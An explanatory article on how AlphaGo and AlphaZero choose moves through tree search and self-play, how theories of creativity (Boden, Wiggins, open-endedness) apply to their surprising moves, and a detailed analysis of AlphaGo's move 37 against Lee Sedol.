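# Novel strategies of superhuman game AIs as evidence about inventive capacity

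## How game-playing AIs choose moves, and why their surprises matter

AlphaGo and AlphaZero are programs that play board games better than any human. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented them between 2016 and 2018. AlphaGo plays Go, and AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Both played moves that experts had rejected or never considered, and professional players have since adopted many of them. Some observers treat those moves as evidence about whether an AI system can invent a course of action that nobody gave it. The strength of that evidence depends on how the programs choose moves and on what the rules of a board game provide before play begins.

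### Go and chess

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones of their colour on the empty intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move after they are placed. Each player tries to surround more of the board than the other. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a string, which the British Go Association's *How to Play* treats as a single unit. The opponent captures the whole string by occupying every empty point next to it. The rules forbid little besides capturing one's own stones and repeating the previous position, so almost every empty point is a legal move. Black has 361 options on the first turn, and the average over a game is about 250 per turn.

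Chess has a smaller board, with 64 squares, and more complicated pieces. Each side starts with sixteen pieces of six kinds, and each kind moves differently. For example, a bishop slides along diagonals and a knight jumps in an L. FIDE, the international chess federation, defines the aim as checkmate, an attack on the opponent's king that leaves the opponent no legal move. A game can also end in a draw. White has 20 legal moves at the start, and a player has about 35 in an average position.

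Chance plays no part in either game, and both players see the whole position. In principle, a computer could therefore play perfectly by working through every continuation to the end, assuming that each player always picks their best move. Programs have solved checkers and noughts and crosses exactly, but Go is far too big. In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, Dean (2026) estimates about 150 moves in a game and about 250 choices at each, which gives a tree of roughly $10^{360}$ positions. The observable universe holds an estimated $10^{80}$ atoms. Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) at Cornell University, regards this scale as the only technical difficulty in Go.

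The tree of chess is smaller than Go's by a factor of more than $10^{200}$, but still too large to search completely. Chess engines, the programs that play or analyse the game, long relied on speed and human expertise. Stockfish, one of the strongest, then judged a position by a weighted sum of features chosen by people, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, and examined tens of millions of positions a second. Nothing comparable worked for Go, where the best programs before AlphaGo played at amateur level.

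### How a program picks one move

AlphaGo's designers reduced the size of the search tree with neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of numbers that training adjusts. Silver and Hassabis (2016) describe two of them in *AlphaGo*. The policy network assigns each legal move a probability of being played or being worth examining, which narrows the search to a few candidates. The value network estimates the expected result of the game from a given position, so the program doesn't have to follow every line of play to the last move.

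A procedure with the name Monte Carlo tree search puts the two networks to work. It explores continuations selectively, through many short trial runs or simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position, follows one line of moves until it reaches a position that is new to the search, obtains a value for that position, and adds the value to the running average of every move along the line. In AlphaZero's version, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, set out, each simulation favours moves with few visits so far, a high probability and a high average value. A simplified rule of this kind follows, at each simulation, the move with the highest score:

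$$\text{score} = \text{average value} + \text{probability} \times \frac{\sqrt{t}}{1 + \text{visits}}$$

Here $t$ is the number of the current simulation, and values run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

Suppose a program has three legal moves, A, B and C, and its policy network gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose every simulation through A returns a value of +0.1, every one through B −0.2, and every one through C +0.5, because C leads to an advantage a few moves later. The program gives a value of 0 to any move it has not yet simulated.

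The search spends the first three simulations on A. By the fourth, these visits have lowered A's score to 0.45 while B's has risen to 0.50, so the search tries B, gets a poor value and returns to A. It first tries C on the 26th simulation, when C's score passes A's. That one visit raises C's average to +0.5, and the search then spends nearly all the remaining simulations on C.

| Move | Probability | Value returned | Visits after 25 simulations | Visits after 800 simulations |
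|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +0.1 | 23 | about 50 |
| B | 0.25 | −0.2 | 2 | about 10 |
| C | 0.05 | +0.5 | 0 | about 740 |

The program then plays the move with the most visits. That would have been A after 25 simulations, but it is C after 800, the number AlphaZero ran for each move in training. So a search can reject the move the policy network ranked first, but only if it runs long enough to try the better one. If the network had given C a probability of one in a thousand, the same rule would not have tried it for more than 11,000 simulations.

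In a real search the values shift as the lines grow longer, and some of the network's estimates are wrong. Silver and colleagues point out that these errors tend to cancel when averaged over many positions, whereas alpha-beta search, the older method of chess engines, takes the best reply at every level and so carries the largest error back up to the decision. AlphaZero's search is also much more selective than a traditional engine's. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, report that a human grandmaster searches hundreds of moves per decision, AlphaZero tens of thousands and a traditional engine tens of millions.

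### Self-play

The probabilities in the example have to come from somewhere, and in AlphaZero they come entirely from self-play, in which a program learns from the results of games against versions of itself. The network starts with random settings, so the first games are close to noise. At the end of each game the program scores the result $z$ as −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the network's settings $\theta$ to make this quantity smaller:

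$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises a value estimate $v$ that missed the actual result. The middle term penalises move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ that differ from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the share of the search's visits that each move received. The last term keeps the adjustable numbers from growing too large.

In the example, training would push the probabilities for A, B and C from 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 towards roughly 0.06, 0.01 and 0.93. When a similar position next comes up, the policy network immediately ranks C first, a move that previously took a long search to find, and the new search can spend its simulations on what follows C. AlphaZero repeated this cycle of search and training over 44 million games of chess. Training also mixed random noise into the network's probabilities for the position on the board, so that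 the search would sometimes try a move rated near zero and low early probabilities would not rule out moves permanently.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

AlphaGo's designers first trained the policy network of the 2016 version on 30 million moves from games between strong human players, until it predicted the human move 57 per cent of the time; the previous record was 44 per cent. They then improved it by self-play. Dean reports that, without any search, the network won 11 per cent of its games against Pachi, an open-source Go program, before self-play and 85 per cent after it. The improved network then played 30 million games against itself, and from these the value network learned to predict the winner from a single position.

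In matches, however, AlphaGo's search took its candidate moves from the network that imitated people. It evaluated the resulting positions with the value network and with rollouts, which are fast simulations of the rest of the game. With this combination, AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. The most famous of the surprises was move 37 in the second game against Lee. The imitating network had put the probability of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000.

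AlphaGo Zero, which came a year and a half later, did not train on human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that it began with random play and took only the positions of the stones as input, whereas earlier versions also used features designed by engineers. It also merged the policy and value networks into one and used no rollouts. After three days of self-play, the program beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0.

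DeepMind then developed AlphaZero by removing the parts of AlphaGo Zero that were specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero relied on the symmetry of the Go board and was built on the assumption that every game ends in a win or a loss, but chess lacks that symmetry and allows draws. DeepMind used one algorithm, with nearly all the same settings, for Go, chess and shogi, and trained a separate network for each. Training for chess took about nine hours, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating the games, and the resulting program won matches against Stockfish.

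### What the rules supply

DeepMind described AlphaZero as having no built-in knowledge of a game beyond its basic rules. Those rules alone give a player the list of legal moves, the exact consequences of each, and an automatic score of the result.

The program's action set is the complete list of moves open to it at a given turn. For Go, AlphaZero's network has 362 outputs, one for each point on the board and one for passing. For chess it has 4,672, which is 64 starting squares multiplied by 73 ways of leaving a square: 56 straight or diagonal moves (eight directions, up to seven squares), eight knight's jumps, and nine ways for a pawn reaching the far side to become something other than a queen. Most of these moves are illegal in any given position, so the program sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the rest.

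The rules also determine the consequences of each move. Silver and colleagues state that AlphaZero has "perfect knowledge of the game rules" and uses it during the search to work out the position after any sequence of moves. The rules don't determine which reply an opponent will choose, but the program can calculate the exact position that follows any given reply. It can also try a disastrous line thousands of times and use up only computing time.

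The rules of a game determine clearly when it is over and who has won, so no person had to judge any of AlphaZero's tens of millions of training games.

These programs can therefore output only legal moves. AlphaZero's network has no output for requesting a larger board, talking an opponent into a mistake or suggesting a different game. It could resign its matches, but a threshold set by the researchers determined when. Every move that astonished the experts was already in the action set, and they were surprised that the program chose it.

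MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, relaxed one of the three conditions. It learned to predict the consequences it needed for planning instead of getting them from the rules, and it played both board games and Atari video games. It still chose from a fixed set of actions and learned from a score that the game provided.

### Two readings of the surprises

People disagree about what these moves show, and even descriptions of them favor one side or the other. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017) said AlphaGo Zero needed three days to "invent advanced strategies undiscovered by human players". One of AlphaGo's engineers, whom Dean quotes with approval, called it "a very, very simple program".

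On one reading, the surprises are an early sign of what capable AI systems will do outside games. Experts had studied Go for more than two thousand years, and a program still found good moves that they had dismissed. A system of comparable strength acting in the world might also find actions that nobody foresaw. If so, it might give scientists ideas they would not have had themselves, but attempts to make it safe by listing the harmful things it might do would probably miss some.

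On the other reading, the programs owed much of their success to the rules of the game. They searched among options that people had defined in advance, with an exact simulator and an automatic referee. Their achievements may be weak evidence of what they could do where nobody has listed the options, the results of an action are uncertain and there is no final score. In 2018, Silver and colleagues at DeepMind raised a related concern, noting that systems with very high skill at a specific task often failed once the task changed even slightly.

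In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026), who co-founded and runs DeepMind, calls move 37 a glimpse of AI's potential to think outside the box. But he sets a higher bar for true invention than finding a new Go strategy. A system would have to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go itself.

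## What would count as inventing a move outside the rules

Hassabis's contrast between finding a strategy and inventing a game resembles an older contrast between exploring a way of thinking and changing it. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the introduction to her book *The Creative Mind*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden counts an idea or object as creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. She distinguishes two senses of "new" and three of "surprising", and many later models of creative machines build on these distinctions.

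### New to whom, and surprising in what way

An idea is P-creative (psychologically creative) if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative (historically creative) if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. If a chess beginner works out unaided that a knight can checkmate a king hemmed in by its own pieces, the idea is P-creative. It is not H-creative, because players have known this pattern, called smothered mate, for centuries.

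Before AlphaGo, DeepMind built a program that learned Breakout, an Atari video game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall to remove its bricks. The program learned to dig a tunnel through the wall, so that the ball bounced around behind it and removed many bricks. According to *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (Lyre, 2019), the developers did not know this trick, but Atari players knew it well. The developers' surprise, though real, would therefore have been poor evidence that the program had found something new to the world.

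Boden's three senses of "surprising" correspond to three forms of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. In chess, a player might combine a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, with a pin, in which a piece cannot move because it shields its own king. For example, a knight can fork the enemy king and queen from a square guarded by a pawn if a bishop pins that pawn, since the pawn then cannot capture the knight.

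Exploratory creativity means finding something new within an accepted set of rules, or "conceptual space". Boden compares it to leaving a motorway for a small road that the driver had never noticed but that was always on the map. In her example of noughts and crosses, people have already made every possible move countless times, whereas in her example of chess, the number of possibilities is so vast that plenty remain to be discovered. A new plan in a chess opening is exploratory, however astonishing, because the rules always allowed it.

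Transformational creativity changes the rules so that previously impossible things become possible. The usual example is August Kekulé's proposal that the carbon atoms of benzene form a ring, which he made when chemists thought of such molecules as chains. An example from chess is castling, in which a player moves the king two squares towards a rook and puts the rook on the king's other side in one turn. The oldest forms of chess had no such move, and anyone who tried it would have broken the rules. Once players accepted it, a range of new plans became possible.

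No move by AlphaGo or AlphaZero could be transformational with respect to the rules of its game, because both programs could output only legal moves. This follows from the definitions alone, so it does not settle how inventive the moves were. Boden recommends asking how creative an idea is, and in which ways, rather than whether it is creative.

### A formal version

Boden describes conceptual spaces loosely, and it is hard to tell from her account where exploring a space ends and transforming it begins. Geraint Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, tried to make the boundary precise with four components. The universe $U$ contains every possible item, including unfinished ones and an empty one from which a search can start. A set of rules $R$ selects the items that belong to the conceptual space. A technique $T$ determines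 how a particular creator gets from one item to the next, and an evaluation $E$ picks out the items that have value. In simplified notation:

$$S = R(U), \qquad D = \text{reach}(T), \qquad V = E(D)$$

$S$ is the conceptual space, $D$ is everything the creator produces by applying $T$ repeatedly, starting from the empty item, and $V$ is the valuable part of $D$. For a chess program, $U$ might contain all sequences of piece movements, legal and illegal. $R$ is then the rules of chess, $T$ is the policy network together with the tree search, and $E$ is the result of the game.

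Boden did not distinguish the rules of a field, $R$, from the techniques a person uses to work in it, $T$. Wiggins separates them because what a field permits differs from what a person can reach in it. An expert organist and a struggling student who both harmonise a hymn tune in the style of Bach follow the same rules but use different techniques.

The rules can therefore permit an item that the creator never reaches, which puts it inside $S$ but outside $D$. In the tree search example above, a short search never tried move C for this reason. (With unlimited time the search would try every legal move, so for a real program $D$ means what it can reach within its computing budget.) Self-play also brings such moves within reach, by improving the technique. Wiggins calls this kind of change T-transformation. He calls a change to the rules R-transformation, which is what Boden had in mind. In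 Wiggins's scheme, AlphaZero's training repeatedly changed $T$ but never changed $R$.

Boden ranks transformation above exploration, but Wiggins disputes this. Changing the rules might add only one dull item to the space, while a creator who keeps the rules might find an item that everyone else has missed. A chess club that let pawns advance three squares on their first move would transform chess, but not necessarily in an interesting way. A Go player could find a winning plan that experts had overlooked for two thousand years without changing any rules.

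In *Transformation Is All You Need*, Sean Luke and Matthew Cronin go further and do without $R$ altogether. They dismiss exploratory creativity as ordinary search, which engineers have studied for over a century, and they doubt that people work with a fixed boundary between valid and invalid ideas. In their view, no rule excluded the benzene ring for Kekulé, but the idea was so unusual that he was unlikely to see it. They describe a creator by the probability that it will find each item next, given what it has already found, and transformation means changing those probabilities.

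By that standard, AlphaZero's training would count as transformational, since it changes the probabilities of moves. The account suits chemistry, where no rulebook lists the molecules a chemist may propose, but it fits board games less well. A professional who dismisses a legal move gives it a low probability, which experience can raise, whereas no amount of training can make AlphaZero play an illegal move. The distinction between $R$ and $T$ is therefore worth keeping for games.

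### Exploration one level up

Rules and techniques can be written as texts in some language, and Wiggins points out that the set of all such texts is itself a universe that a creator can search. Like the original search, this one needs a test of which texts are well-formed rules, a method of getting from one text to another, and an evaluation. He counts a new combination of rules and technique as valuable if it leads to at least one new item that is acceptable under the original evaluation $E$. Transformational creativity, in which a system changes its rules, is therefore exploratory creativity applied to rules and techniques.

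The AI researcher Alan Bundy had conjectured this in 1994. He later illustrated it with rugby in a reply to Boden that appears under the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010). Players look for new tactics within the laws of rugby. The governing board changes the laws, for example to speed up a slow game or to punish dangerous behaviour in the scrum. To the players, the board transforms the game, but the board is also exploring, because it looks through possible laws for ones that make rugby safer or more attractive.

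If this is right, an action is only ever outside some particular set of rules, and a larger set may well include it. The objection that AlphaZero only picked from the available moves is then weaker than it seems, because a critic could equally say that the rugby board only picks from the possible laws of rugby.

Bundy responds by asking who built the larger space. When a program changes its own rules, a programmer has usually determined in advance which changes it can make. Bundy regards determining those changes as the hard part of transformation, which leaves the program with exploration. In her reply, Boden agreed that the line between exploration and transformation is not sharp. But she thought that programs whose rules evolve through random variation and selection might be an exception to Bundy's argument, because their space evolves too.

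Wiggins still thinks the contrast is meaningful. The rules $R$ represent what a community agrees on, whereas $T$ belongs to one creator, so a change in $R$ that others accept alters what all of them can do. He also requires a transforming creator to be aware, in some sense, of the rules it follows, because otherwise it could not search among alternatives to them. He would class a lucky accident as serendipity. AlphaZero is far from meeting this awareness requirement, because its training has no mechanism for proposing a different rule.

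### Inventing a game as deep as Go

AlphaGo searched for moves within the rules of Go, while the test that Hassabis restated in March 2026 requires a system to search among possible sets of rules. In the conversation *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he says he would want several examples of this kind before considering a system even a candidate for artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. The examples could also include new physics or a conjecture that mathematicians agree is meaningful.

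In another version of the test, developers would train a system only on what people knew by 1910 and see whether it arrived at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis says that current systems clearly could not do this, and that asking the right question is the hardest part of science. At a Stanford event in June 2026, he still described AlphaGo's strategies as the moment he had been waiting for, when an AI system came up with something novel, but added that there are further levels of creativity (McDowell, 2026).

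Programs have already invented playable games, so the hard part of the test is inventing one "as deep as Go". No automatic score measures depth. The rules of Go fit on a page, but players needed many centuries to discover how deep the game is. A program could generate thousands of rulebooks and calculate the play under each one exactly, but the final positions would not show which games deserved such long study. Hassabis mentions agreement among mathematicians as the check on a new conjecture, but he names no comparable check for a game.

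The test therefore mainly measures whether a program can judge the value of its options, and only partly whether it can go beyond a given list of them. If a program's designers listed a million rulebooks and it picked out one for a game as good as Go, it would pass, even though people had supplied every option.

### Novel and learnable to an observer

Wiggins excludes surprise from his scheme because he regards it as a reaction of the audience, not a property of the creator. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead make the audience central. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), they call a system open-ended, relative to some observer, if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable.

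Let $L(k,n)$ be the average error that the observer makes in predicting item $n$ after seeing the first $k$ items. The output is novel if, for every $k$ and every later item $n$, some still later item $m$ is harder to predict:

$$L(k,m) > L(k,n)$$

It is learnable if seeing more of the earlier items always reduces the error, so that for all $k < j < n$:

$$L(j,n) < L(k,n)$$

A television showing random noise fails the test of novelty, because a viewer soon learns that every pattern is equally likely and has nothing more to learn. If the television instead keeps jumping to arbitrary new channels, it fails the test of learnability, because the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next. Output that passes both tests surprises people "in a way that makes sense in retrospect", a phrase that Hughes and colleagues take from Lisa Soros, another researcher on open-endedness.

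AlphaGo is the first example of an open-ended system that Hughes and colleagues give. The items are the successive versions of the program during training, and the observer is an expert human player. Suppose an expert who has studied only version 1 wrongly predicts 50 per cent of version 5's moves and 60 per cent of version 10's. The rising error is a sign of novelty. If the same expert also studies versions 2 to 4 and then gets only 40 per cent of version 5's moves wrong, the output is also learnable. These numbers are invented, but Hughes and colleagues cite evidence that AlphaGo's play was both novel and learnable. It won with moves that professionals would rarely play, and people who studied its play improved their results against it.

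The verdict may depend on the observer. Someone who already knew perfect play would find no version of the program novel. An average amateur would find the versions novel early on but would later stop learning from them, because their style would be too strange to copy. The verdict also depends on the time span, because Go is finite and a program that kept improving would eventually run out of improvements. Hughes and colleagues allow for such limits by calling a system open-ended up to a certain time horizon. For AdA, an agent that learned tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, they estimate a horizon of about a month of training, because its novelty then began to level off even though the world offered 25 billion variants of its tasks.

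They also call AlphaGo narrow. The rules of Go keep the search manageable, and people can learn from the results largely because people invented the game. In their view, self-play of this kind cannot by itself produce science or technology that combines ideas from distant fields. They describe the general-purpose models of 2024 as the opposite, broad but not open-ended, because developers typically trained them on fixed datasets.

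AlphaGo meets a formal standard of novelty even though it only chooses among a few hundred points on a board. Open-endedness depends on how a system's output compares with an observer's expectations, so a system can be open-ended without adding any options to its action set. A system can also depart from the rules without doing anything novel.

### Options, consequences and score

A board game supplies a list of options, their exact consequences and an automatic score. "Outside the rules" can mean that any one of these is missing.

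A legal move that no expert would play is still entirely inside the rules, which list it, determine the position that follows, and score the finished game. It is outside only the technique $T$ of human players. If the move turns out to be good, the experts' surprise is evidence that the program reached a part of the space that they did not, and reaching it can be a considerable achievement.

Castling was a new option when players introduced it. AlphaZero's design shows how close a program can come to such a change without being able to make it. Its network has an output for a two-square sideways step from every square where the board has room for one, and the program uses one of these outputs to castle. A version of AlphaZero for chess without castling could keep the same outputs, but the program would always set the probability of that step to zero for the king. Even if it did not, nothing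 in the simulator would make the rook jump over the king. Someone has to write that consequence into the rules, after which the simulator can apply it exactly. But game scores cannot establish whether castling makes chess better, because checkmate decides the winner under either set of rules, so the players have to decide which set they prefer.

Wiggins calls something an aberration if a creator's technique produces it but the agreed rules exclude it. He chose the negative word deliberately, to reflect the hostility that changes of style often meet. If the audience values the result, he suggests extending the rules to admit it, as chess players did with castling. If not, he suggests that the creator change technique.

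Bribing the referee is an aberration that the chess community rejects, but a win obtained this way counts in the tournament table like any other until somebody finds out. Bribery is not on any list of moves, and no rule determines whether the referee will take the money, refuse it or report the player. Because bribery is very old, a program that came up with it would have gone outside the rules of chess without producing anything H-creative, although the idea might be new to the program.

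Unlike bribery, using a coin to turn a screw breaks no rule, though nobody had listed it among a coin's uses. Some theorists argue that nobody could list all the uses of an object in advance. Physics determines what happens, but the person may have to try the coin to find out whether it fits the slot. The score is simple if the goal is to turn the screw, but there is no score for someone who is just wondering what a coin might be good for.

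Any of the three can also be missing alone or in other combinations. MuZero lacked only the exact consequences. A person who composes chess problems has legal moves and exact consequences, but no rule that measures the beauty of a solution. Boden found the same obstacle in programs that evolve coloured images by randomly altering their own rules. The alterations were easy to program, but stating what makes an image good was so hard that people had to pick the best images in each generation.

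| Case | List of options | Exact consequences | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal move no expert would play | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A move by MuZero | Yes | No | Yes |
| Composing a beautiful chess problem | Yes | Yes | No |
| Introducing castling | No | Once someone writes the rule | No |
| Inventing a game as deep as Go | Depends on the program | Yes | No |
| Bribing the referee | No | No | Yes |
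| Turning a screw with a coin | No | No | Yes, given the goal |

Hassabis looks for nearly the same three things when he chooses scientific problems for AI: a huge space of combinations to search, enough data or a simulator to learn what that space is like, and a clear objective. Predicting the shapes of proteins met all three criteria. An average protein has about $10^{300}$ possible shapes, biologists had already determined some 150,000 structures by experiment, and a natural objective was to minimise the energy of the folded molecule. The main difference from a board game was that no rulebook stated the consequences, so DeepMind's AlphaFold had to learn them from data.

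## Move 37: the game record and what the search did

AlphaGo played its most famous move on 10 March 2016, in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol in Seoul. It played Black and so moved first. Lee had lost the first game the day before. In *8 years later*, he recalls that he had expected to win easily and had underestimated the program. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank who gave the English commentary, told the American Go E-Journal that AlphaGo's play in the first game was clearly strong but that he saw nothing original in it.

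AlphaGo's openings had looked even more ordinary against Fan Hui five months earlier. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* describes familiar joseki (established corner sequences considered fair to both sides) and cautious extensions that modern engines rate as inefficient. Redmond had thought those openings too orthodox for Black, who must make up the points White receives for moving second. In the second game against Lee, he saw unconventional, fast moves that put Lee under pressure from the start.

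### A shoulder hit on the fifth line

Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don’t Care*, traces the preparation for move 37 back to Black's 13th move. Professionals would have extended along the bottom edge, but AlphaGo played at the top. Its 15th move was a peep, a threat to cut between two enemy stones. Players usually save such a peep for much later, and never play it before extending at the bottom. AlphaGo added move 29 in the same area, and in Kierulf's view move 37 then made the whole plan work.

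Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone on the side that faces the centre. It blocks that stone's path to the middle and encourages the opponent to extend along the edge underneath. The opponent then gains territory along the edge, while the player who made the shoulder hit gains a wall of stones facing the centre. The wall is useful only if it later helps to surround points or to attack.

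Whether this trade is good depends on how far it is from the edge. A stone on the third line has two empty points between it and the edge, and one on the fourth line has three. Players traditionally accepted giving an opponent territory along the third line in return for a wall above it, but they considered territory along the fourth line too much to give up. In an interview reproduced in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, says Go players learn from a very young age to play a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line. AlphaGo played its shoulder hit on the fifth line, against a white stone on the fourth.

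*Stonefight at the Goke Corral* recounts that Redmond at first took the move for a transmission error. Others suspected that the person placing AlphaGo's stones had misplaced the stone. In *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum thread that ran during the game, one player passed on a rumour that Gu Li and other Chinese professionals had laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves, possibly this one. The move also surprised DeepMind's staff. Marc Lanctot, who watched from the London office, told Dharna et al. that his colleague Lucas Baker, a strong player who was explaining the game to the room, stopped in mid-commentary. The group then spent an hour or two discussing what the plan might be.

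Lee spent more than 12 minutes of his two-hour allowance on his reply. He later said he had thought AlphaGo was a machine that calculated probabilities, but that this move changed his mind. Google DeepMind quotes him as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

### How good the move was

AlphaGo won when Lee resigned after 211 moves. Hassabis calls move 37 decisive because, about a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Silver says the move formed a pattern in the middle of the board that eventually won the game. Kierulf, writing on the day of the game, described a more modest effect, with AlphaGo getting about 10 points of territory in that area.

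Redmond's account of the game gives the move a smaller role. He thought Lee had a good chance of winning until the middle game, and that AlphaGo built up its lead almost unnoticed after Lee played "a few slack moves". But according to the forum thread, another professional commentator, Myungwan Kim, said around move 150 that Lee had made no mistakes, except perhaps declining one fight at the top of the board.

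Stronger engines now allow a check of move 37 that no commentator could make in 2016. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports an analysis by KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than the AlphaGo of 2016. KataGo would have exchanged one other pair of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit. In recent versions of KataGo, the estimated chance of winning barely changes over move 37 and the next few moves. Lee's reply was good, and both players had alternatives of about the same value.

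Move 37 was an excellent move, but probably not the one that won the game. In Go, a move can only preserve or worsen the result that perfect play would give from the current position, so a player wins from an even position only because the opponent makes mistakes. Move 37 may have helped to cause Lee's mistakes by leading him into unfamiliar positions and using up his time. But an unexpected bad move could have done the same, so this effect is not evidence of the program's insight into Go.

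Surprise was also a poor guide to quality during the match. Early in the fifth game AlphaGo played another odd move, and Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) said it had looked like a mistake but could have been a creative and effective new idea. Human players have made famous surprising moves too. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* mentions an 1846 game called "Reddened Ear", in which a champion realised after an unexpected move in the centre that he was in danger on two fronts. Move 37 was unusual because the best players in the world thought it was wrong, but a much stronger engine later confirmed the move.

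### What "1 in 10,000" measures

The day after the game, Redmond said that one of AlphaGo's programmers had gone through the program's files and found a probability of "something like one in ten thousand" for the move. Some accounts wrongly present this as AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) explains that AlphaGo resigned when that estimate fell below 10 per cent, so it would have resigned at one in 10,000.

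As Dean explains, the number came from the policy network that imitated people, and it estimates how likely a strong human player was to choose that point. The network was trained on 160,000 games played on KGS, an online Go server, by players with server ranks from 6 to 9 dan. Few of them were anywhere near Lee's level, so the figure is weak evidence of what another world champion might have done.

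The 1-in-10,000 figure is also less extreme than it sounds. With 36 stones on the board, about 325 points were empty, and most of them were bad places to play. An equal split of the network's probability would have given each point about 1 in 325, and move 37 got roughly a thirtieth of that. Many useless moves would have scored as low or lower. It's unclear how accurate the network's probabilities were for such unlikely moves. Silver and colleagues tested how often its first choice matched the human move, which does not show whether people play its 1-in-10,000 moves once in 10,000 times.

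Even so, the figure shows that imitation of human games alone does not explain move 37. A program that always played the network's favourite move would never have chosen it, and one that picked moves at random according to the network's probabilities would have played it about once in 10,000 such positions.

### How the search could choose it

At each step of a simulation, AlphaGo followed the move $a$ with the highest sum of two terms:

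$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) = c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

This is the simplified rule from the earlier example with an adjustable constant, $c$, added. For a move $a$ in position $s$, $Q(s,a)$ is the average value so far, on the same scale from −1 to +1, $P(s,a)$ is the policy network's probability, or prior, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of visits. The sum under the root counts the visits to all moves in the position. The second term, $u$, is a bonus for moves the search has examined little, and $c$ sets its weight.

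Silver and colleagues give $c = 5$ for the match against Fan Hui. For a move with a prior of 0.0001 and no visits, the bonus is then $0.0005$ times the square root of the total visits:

| Total visits to the position | Bonus for the unvisited move | Equivalent in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 2.5 percentage points |
| 40,000 | 0.10 | 5 points |
| 160,000 | 0.20 | 10 points |
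| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 25 points |

Suppose the search has spent nearly all its visits on one conventional move, which has a prior of 0.5 and an average value of +0.1, or a 55 per cent chance of winning, and that an unvisited move starts with a value of 0. The search will try the unlikely move once its bonus exceeds 0.1 plus the small bonus that the conventional move still receives, which takes about 50,000 visits. In an even position, where the conventional move has a value of 0, it would take only about 5,000.

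A single visit is an unreliable test of a move, however. AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, which counted as +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. If the value network gave the new position +0.3, the first visit would return +0.65 after a won rollout and −0.35 after a lost one. A win would bring the search immediately back to the move. After a loss, the lower average and the smaller bonus would keep the search away until the total passed 3 million visits. Redmond described move 37 as on the edge of AlphaGo's search, and in this simplified calculation luck could decide whether the search soon returned to such a move.

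AlphaGo had enough computing power to reach such totals. It ran about 1,000 rollouts a second on each processor thread, and the larger version that played Fan Hui used 1,202 processors. That makes about a million a second at most, although the single machine that managed the search tree may have kept the real rate well below this. The program also kept the relevant part of its tree from one turn to the next and continued to search during its opponent's turn. It searched for longer if the most visited move did not have the highest value. This rule favours moves found late in the search, because such a move may have the highest value long before it has the most visits.

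These calculations show how the method could work, but they do not reconstruct the search of 10 March. The constant of 5 comes from the version that played Fan Hui. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes the version that played Lee as similar but with larger networks, and that version's search settings may also have differed. AlphaGo also rescaled the policy network's probabilities before the search used them, with a softmax temperature of 0.67. Under the usual convention, a temperature below 1 makes small probabilities even smaller, so the search would have needed more visits than in the example.

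The formula also helps with a conflict between sources over the probability of move 37. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) follows an article in *Wired* and puts it at close to one in ten million. With that prior, the search in the example would have needed about 40 billion visits before it first tried the move, and still about 5 million in an exactly even position. One in 10,000 fits much better with a program that found the move within minutes, and it agrees with what Redmond heard at the time.

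A bonus only makes the search more likely to examine a move. To choose it, AlphaGo also needed an evaluation that went against human habit. Its value network could provide one because it learned from the results of self-play. Silver and colleagues report that, for the version that played Lee, DeepMind trained this network on fast games that AlphaGo played against itself. The value network of the earlier version, which played Fan Hui, learned from games in which the program played one legal move completely at random and the self-play policy network then finished the game. Its training data therefore included the results of millions of moves that no sensible player would make.

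DeepMind could have used the self-play network to propose candidate moves, but AlphaGo played better when they came from the network trained to imitate human players. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas the self-play network had learned to concentrate on a single best move. Imitating human players thus made AlphaGo stronger on average, even though it nearly caused the search to miss move 37.

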